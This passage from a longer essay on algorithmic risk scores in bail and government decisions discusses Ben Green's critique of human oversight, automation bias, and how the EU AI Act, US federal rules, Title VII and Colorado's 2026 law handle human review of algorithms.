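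The jailing figure is a problem for Green because his own test is whether a reform reduces incarceration, and few proposals promise to cut the jail population by two fifths without more crime. His practical answer is that the algorithm makes the decisions in the simulation, while judges make them in real courts. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia overrode so many recommendations for leniency that most of the expected gain disappeared. This is a good reason to doubt that showing judges a score would cut jailing by 41.9%, but it doesn't show that a court that followed the algorithm would fail to get a large part of that reduction.

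Green also rejects the choice between a flawed judge and a flawed algorithm as a false one, since a government can instead change what it does with risky defendants. This is persuasive advice for a legislature, but it is weaker against someone who wants to do both, by narrowing the set of defendants a court may detain and using a score for those who remain. Green could still object that the score lends legitimacy to the detention that is left, but this is the least tested premise of the argument.

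### Bias that someone can measure

Another defence is that a score leaves a record. According to The Appeal, one of the supporters' main arguments is that people can observe, study and correct an algorithm's bias in ways that do not work for human bias. ProPublica could check COMPAS because each defendant had a written score, and nobody can run the same check on a judge's private impressions. Some supporters add that building an algorithm forces officials to state how they trade one goal against another.

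Green replies that this clarity covers only the decision under study. If an analysis considers only release and jail, it leaves out any third option, however precisely it describes the trade-off between those two. Green and Chen's experiments also indicate that an audit of the score does not capture how a judge uses it.

Yet Green sees a use for the same visibility. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a Black man's death sentence despite statistical evidence of racial disparity in Georgia, partly because it considered discretion essential to criminal justice. Green suggests that if courts standardise their decisions with scores, they will find it harder to explain a racial gap as the product of many separate judgments. But Green doubts that statistics alone would persuade them, and notes that the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* allowed COMPAS despite ProPublica's findings.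 Both sides accept that scores can expose inequality, but they disagree about whether officials should respond by adjusting the score or by changing the system it belongs to.

### Better design or firmer rules

Many failures in practice seem to come from how risk scores are used, which a court could try to fix. In Santa Cruz County, California, judges agreed with 84% of recommendations to detain but only 47% of recommendations to release, according to Human Rights Watch figures reported by The Appeal. In Alameda County, judges set bail for three quarters of the defendants labelled "low-risk". A state could make release automatic below a certain score, or require a hearing before a judge departs from the recommendation.

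Risk labels can also mislead judges. The federal courts' pretrial tool sorts defendants into five levels, and a judge might assume that level five means a risk of 80% or more. The Appeal reports that fewer than 20% of the people in the top group face a new charge while released. The courts could easily print the actual percentage beside each level.

In 2020 Green conceded little on this point, arguing that the dangers are inherent in treating justice as a set of prediction problems, not a result of poor implementation. Green's example against firmer rules is the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, in which Congress, worried about racial disparities, bound judges to mandatory guidelines. This moved power to prosecutors, and both imprisonment and racial disparities increased. New Jersey's gun charges and ICE's altered tool are more recent warnings that officials can later make a binding recommendation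 stricter or more lenient as they choose.

The warning also applies to the reforms that Green prefers, because a later legislature can widen the list of offences that allow detention. Green's position is less absolute than the strongest passages of the 2020 article, since Green also proposes ways to use algorithms better. That article suggests that a government could let its authority to use an algorithm expire unless an assessment of its effects supports renewal. The later article recommends experiments on how people respond to an algorithm before any agency adopts it.

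### Reformers change sides

In 2018 more than 100 civil-rights, digital-justice and community groups objected to courts replacing money bail with risk scores (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*). Green and Chen write that the groups feared, among other things, that a focus on risk would lead judges to treat defendants more harshly. The 2021 experiment on detention and loans tested a version of that prediction.

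The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which developed the Public Safety Assessment used in the Dane County trial, answered on 31 July 2018. It said that its tool neither makes release decisions nor replaces a judge's discretion, and that judges could choose to consider it "or not". It agreed that tools should be transparent, that independent researchers should check them regularly and that reform needed more than a score.

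The foundation reassured critics that judges remain free to ignore the score, but the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated come from a system in which judges must follow it. A supporter can consistently hold both positions only by accepting that the gains in a real court will be smaller.

On 7 February 2020, about a week after the conference where Green presented the first article, the Pretrial Justice Institute, one of the main promoters of risk assessment tools, changed its mind about them. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) said that it had been wrong to make scores part of its plan for reform. It had expected them to raise release rates and reduce racial gaps. Some places released many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both. Where reform had worked, the institute credited a commitment to jailing fewer people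 and help with needs such as transport and treatment, rather than any tool. It had always opposed using scores to decide on detention, and now also opposed using them to set curfews, electronic monitoring and other conditions of release.

The Pretrial Justice Institute objected mainly that the tools learn from data shaped by racism, so using them deepens the inequality. Better data would in principle resolve this objection, but Green's would apply even with perfect data.

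Researchers who supported the tools replied quickly. A group of criminologists and law professors led by James Austin, Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan said that scores "can support the effectiveness of other reform efforts", the University of Virginia reported. The three later reviewed the evidence on whether the tools are inaccurate, racially biased or likely to increase detention. Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform* lists these as opponents' three main concerns. NAPSA (2024), the association of agencies that supervise defendants before trial, also says that most studies found no bias or disparities in the tools. Its members work with such tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Even if NAPSA is right, the finding is about the scores themselves, and studies of Green's perfect score would reach the same result.

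Courts did not follow the institute's lead. According to opponents writing in Law360's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible*, the Conference of Chief Justices, which represents the heads of the state court systems, kept its endorsement, and scores were still in use in more than 20 states. The opponents had sent the chief justices a letter of objections, and the only reply was an email from Ohio's chief justice pointing out a typographical error.

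### California votes on cash bail

California voters faced a version of the false choice Green describes. In 2018 the state legislature voted to replace cash bail with a system based on risk scores, which would have made California the first state to do so completely. The bail industry forced a referendum, Proposition 25, before the law could take effect. In November 2020, 56.4% of voters rejected the law, by about 9.4 million votes to 7.2 million, according to GameTimePA's *2020 California Proposition 25* (2020).

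The law's opponents had little in common. Bail companies, which wanted to keep their business, paid for much of the campaign, VentureBeat reported. The president of the NAACP's California branch and the director of a crime victims' group signed the official argument against the law (UC Law SF archive, 2020). A committee on the left, which also wanted to end cash bail, warned that the law would "automate racial profiling" and give judges unchecked power. Senator Scott Wiener, who co-wrote the law, called its defeat "absolutely devastating" and described money bail as "classist and racist", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 25, which would have abolished California’s cash bail system, is rejected* (2020).

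Before the vote, the Public Policy Institute of California forecast that, under the law, about 40% of people then spending more than two days in jail after a misdemeanour booking would get out within 12 hours, according to HuffPost. But the county would hold about 49% of booked Black people for a risk assessment, compared with 37% of booked white people. To judge the law by that gap, voters would have needed to know the equivalent gap under cash bail. HuffPost added that New Jersey, which sharply reduced money bail from 2017, had seen similar results to those forecast.

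The vote does not show what voters thought of risk scores, because a "no" could mean support for cash bail or opposition to scores. The result is still awkward for Green's argument, since opponents on the left had rejected a choice between two systems they considered bad, and the immediate effect was that cash bail survived. Defendants who could not pay stayed in jail, and EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) noted that California counties already using scores could keep using them. Green would presumably reply that campaigners should have been offered something else, such as a law that limits detention directly.

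Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has tried something closer to that. Under a 2019 settlement, it stopped requiring cash bail for misdemeanours after a finding that its old system worsened poverty without "meaningfully" promoting public safety. A ruling upheld the policy in October 2026 (Nguyen 2026, *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld*). The policy lowers the stakes of the decision for a whole class of defendants, which is what Green means by structural reform. It doesn't settle how a judge should assess someone accused of a felony, and most of the dispute about scores concerns defendants whom a court may still detain.

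## Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Governments can lower the stakes of a decision, as Harris County did with misdemeanour bail, but more often they keep the algorithm and require a person to oversee it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green 2021; journal version 2022) examines 41 such policies, including statutes, bills, official guidance and manuals for particular risk scores. Green argues that policymakers took for granted that officials can oversee algorithms effectively.

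### What the policies ask of people

Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision seriously affects them. Such a rule does not cover a judge who reads a score before setting bail, and an agency can avoid it for almost any other tool by having a clerk approve the output.

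The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That depends on what the lender's staff do with the scores, so nobody could settle it by inspecting the algorithm. Green and Chen's volunteers, who moved 61% of the way to the score on average, might well meet the test, while the European Commission's professionals, who mostly ignored their system, probably would not.

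Other policies, including the Wisconsin notice, treat the algorithm's output as advice and stress that the official is free to disagree. Green objects that people accept poor advice, reject good advice, and can add racial disparities when they override the algorithm.

The most demanding policies ask for "meaningful" oversight. European data-protection regulators, for example, say that review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. These policies often expect the reviewer to understand how the algorithm reached its result. Green doubts that understanding helps much, and the lending experiment described earlier supports this doubt, since explanations led people to follow a biased model more closely. Green also told the Financial Times in February 2025 that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule,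 according to the Ford School (2025), the University of Michigan policy school where Green teaches.

### Cover for poor tools

Green's second criticism is that if reviewers cannot catch an algorithm's mistakes, requiring human review makes a faulty tool look safe enough to buy. It also shifts blame to the reviewer. If a judge jails someone because of a wrong score, the vendor can say the score was only advice, and the county can say the judge made the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the judge's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

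Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. Requiring facts is a safeguard, but requiring a human assessor offers less protection if the assessor tends to agree with the system.

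The evidence for this second flaw is weaker than for the first. A direct test would compare the tools agencies bought where the law required a human reviewer with the tools they bought elsewhere. The criticism is also less convincing where reviewers can correct a tool's errors. Allegheny County's screeners often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, so a rule that kept the screeners in charge protected some children.

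### Evidence first, then public approval

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main way to regulate government algorithms. First, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Then the public would review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

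Suppose a county court asked for permission to use a pretrial score like the one Green and Chen built. (This illustration of the test is not Green's own and relies mostly on later evidence.) The court would have a respectable case for using an algorithm, because pretrial release depends largely on a prediction, the score is calibrated by race, and it predicted better than volunteers did. Opponents would reply that the score leaves out the harm of jail, and the court would have to explain who weighs that harm and how.

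The court would have more trouble with the evidence on oversight, and what the court needed to show would depend on the job it gave the judge.

| What the court says the judge will do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Catch the score's mistakes | 90% of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it |
| Correct the score's racial bias | No test on sitting judges of a warning about race |
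| Make better decisions because of the score | No gain in the accuracy of cash-bail decisions in the Dane County trial |

On this evidence, the court should fail the test. It could then propose a design that automatically releases everyone below a certain score and sends only the other cases to a judge. For the people released automatically, it would need evidence that the score identifies low-risk defendants, but none about judges' skill. A test meant to restrain the use of algorithms could therefore lead a court to rely on one more heavily.

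A child-welfare agency would do better. The randomised trial in Colorado is the kind of evidence Green asks for, though its results were only moderately strong.

The best choice of algorithm can also depend on who reviews its decisions. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the policymaker who chooses an algorithm from the official who applies it. They prove that a policymaker who ignores the official's overrides can choose the wrong algorithm, even if the official is allowed to change only a small share of cases.

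Suppose that 50 men and 50 women apply to an employment office for 20 training places. The policymaker wants equal shares, and picks an algorithm that recommends ten men and ten women. The office lets its staff change 4% of the recommendations. If they take two women off the list and put two men on it, they have changed four cases in a hundred, and the result is 12 men and eight women. Women's selection rate is now 67% of men's, which fails the four-fifths rule. An algorithm that recommended 12 women and eight men would have produced equal shares with the same staff. (The numbers are invented.)

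Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the algorithm that gives the best result when staff override it in the worst way they might. This protects the policymaker's goal, but in the example it means adopting a tool that favours women to offset staff who favour men, and a court might well strike the tool down. The example suggests that evidence gathered for Green's test in one office may not hold in another.

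### Cost, delay and the untested judge

By the rough calculation given earlier, a trial would need about 16 times as many cases as Dane County's to detect the extra racial gap in detention that Green and Chen simulated in 2021. Few counties could run a trial that large alone. They could pool their cases, or a state could run a single trial, but the approval would then rest partly on evidence about other counties' judges. A less ambitious standard, such as ruling out a gap of eight points, is feasible but would miss the effect that worried Green and Chen.

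Review also takes time. If the Colorado score did reduce injuries, a year of hearings would have meant more injured children. Green's supporters can answer that an agency cannot know whether a tool works until someone has tested it, and that a year's delay might protect families from a bad one. An agency could address both concerns by running a randomised trial first and seeking approval afterwards, though under Green's proposal, which puts approval before adoption, the public would at least have to agree to the trial.

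The most serious objection to Green's test is that nobody applies it to officials working without an algorithm. A judge who sets bail by intuition does not have to show that the decisions are accurate or even-handed, and the research in earlier sections gives little reason to assume that they are. Suppose a trial finds that judges detain Black defendants more often than white defendants, by ten percentage points when they work alone and by eight when they see a score, and that they cannot tell when the score is wrong. On a strict reading of Green's test, the planned oversight has failed and the court must do without the score, which returns the gap to ten points.

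The problem is easier to fix than it looks, because a proper trial needs a comparison group of unaided judges. The agency would then have figures for judges with and without the algorithm, and the public could vote on the comparison. Green's proposal allows this, but the rules would have to require it. Otherwise, an agency that never proposes an algorithm never has to produce figures about its own staff.

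### What current law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main laws follows Green's design. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. In the United States, a White House memorandum governs federal agencies' own AI, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act governs employers. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027.

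| | Must someone test the algorithm? | Must someone test the decisions people make with it? | Must findings of bias reach the person deciding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | No | Indirectly, through the instructions for use |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | Yes | No, but operators need training and assessment | No explicit duty |
| Title VII, employers | No | No, but employers can be liable for the results | No |
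| Colorado | No | No | Only known limitations, and only for a reviewer after a complaint |

### The EU's clause on over-reliance

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act calls this automation bias and mentions systems that give recommendations in particular. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

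The clause addresses the right problem but sets a weak standard, because someone can be aware of the tendency and still have it. In the Commission's own experiment, knowing about a system's bias did not protect the professionals. No provision sets a maximum rate of over-reliance or requires anyone to measure how often overseers accept a wrong recommendation.

The Act is stricter about the system itself. Developers must test it, examine the training data for possible bias and take steps to reduce any they find. Their instructions to users must include, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. A bank might learn from these that its credit model is less accurate for women. The loan officer should learn this too, because overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations. But the Act leaves it to the bank to pass on the figure in a usable form.

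These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the "digital omnibus" moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, European regulators cannot enforce Article 14, though it is a guide to what they will expect.

### Federal agencies and disparate impact

Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, AI counts as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person reviews that decision. This avoids the loophole in rules limited to solely automated decisions. Federal agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply,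 and must stop using systems that fall short unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Agencies must also train and assess the people who operate the system, which is closer to Green's demand than anything in Article 14. But an employee can pass the training and still follow the tool's mistakes, and the memorandum doesn't require agencies to compare decisions made with and without the tool. The 2024 version required agencies to check whether AI that affects people's rights produces significant disparities between groups. The current memorandum dropped that requirement, though the impact assessment still has to cover civil rights. It doesn't apply to state courts or to the federal courts, which have their own pretrial tool.

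Disparate-impact law comes closest to testing what people decide, because it starts from results. An employer whose recruiters use a fair score unfairly can be liable for the resulting gap in hiring. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that fair final results do not excuse an unfair test earlier in the process. Black candidates had passed Connecticut's written test at 68% of the white rate, and those who failed could sue even though the state promoted Black candidates at a higher overall rate than white ones. An employer can therefore be liable for disparities caused by either the algorithm or the people using it.

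The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules. Title VII's ban remains because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and workers can still sue. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling.

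Defendants in criminal courts have much less legal protection left. The repealed Justice Department rules applied to courts that receive federal money, but private individuals could not enforce them after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Now that the department no longer enforces them either, a defendant who objects to a pretrial score's racial effects will usually have to prove intentional discrimination.

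Title VII also limits what a recruiter may do with a bias disclosure. Since 1991 it has prohibited adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. If an AI rating counts as an employment test, a recruiter who learns that it underrates women by five points may not add five points to every woman's score. The employer can replace or repair the test, so the finding is more useful to the people who choose the tool than to the recruiter who reads its ratings.

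### Colorado starts again

Colorado's first AI law, from 2024, would have required organisations to assess their systems for discrimination, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge went ahead. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it leaves out the impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care.

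The remaining requirements are mostly notice and human review. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires organisations to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers jobs, lending, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, but does not list bail or sentencing.

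The definition of meaningful review is unusually specific. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the primary evidence and have enough information to understand the tool's main factors and material limitations. The definition also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output", so an enforcer would need evidence of how the reviewer behaves. A reviewer who upholds 95 of 100 decisions may be deferring to the tool or may have found 95 sound decisions. One way to tell would be to include cases with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, but the law doesn't require this.

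The law also does not require anyone to look for bias. Developers must tell the organisations that use their tools about "known limitations", and the reviewer must be able to understand the material ones. A developer who has never compared error rates for men and women has no known difference between them to report. The official who made the original decision has no right to this information, because the conditions apply only to the reviewer.

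California's new rules for businesses start on the same day but apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A business falls outside them if someone knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In Colorado, a tool that only assists a person can still be covered. If a recruiter reads an AI ranking before choosing, Colorado's law could therefore cover the ranking even if California's rules don't.

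Colorado's attorney general must settle the details by 1 January. According to the law firm Seyfarth, draft rules filed in August would require human review to be staffed and documented, with an independent reviewer where feasible. In October, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the state had published no figures on the cost of compliance. The Chamber asked for at least a year's delay after the final rules or, failing that, staged deadlines with human review among the first duties to apply.

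Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many organisations failed to correct a violation in time. The report does not have to include how often or for whom reviewers changed a decision.
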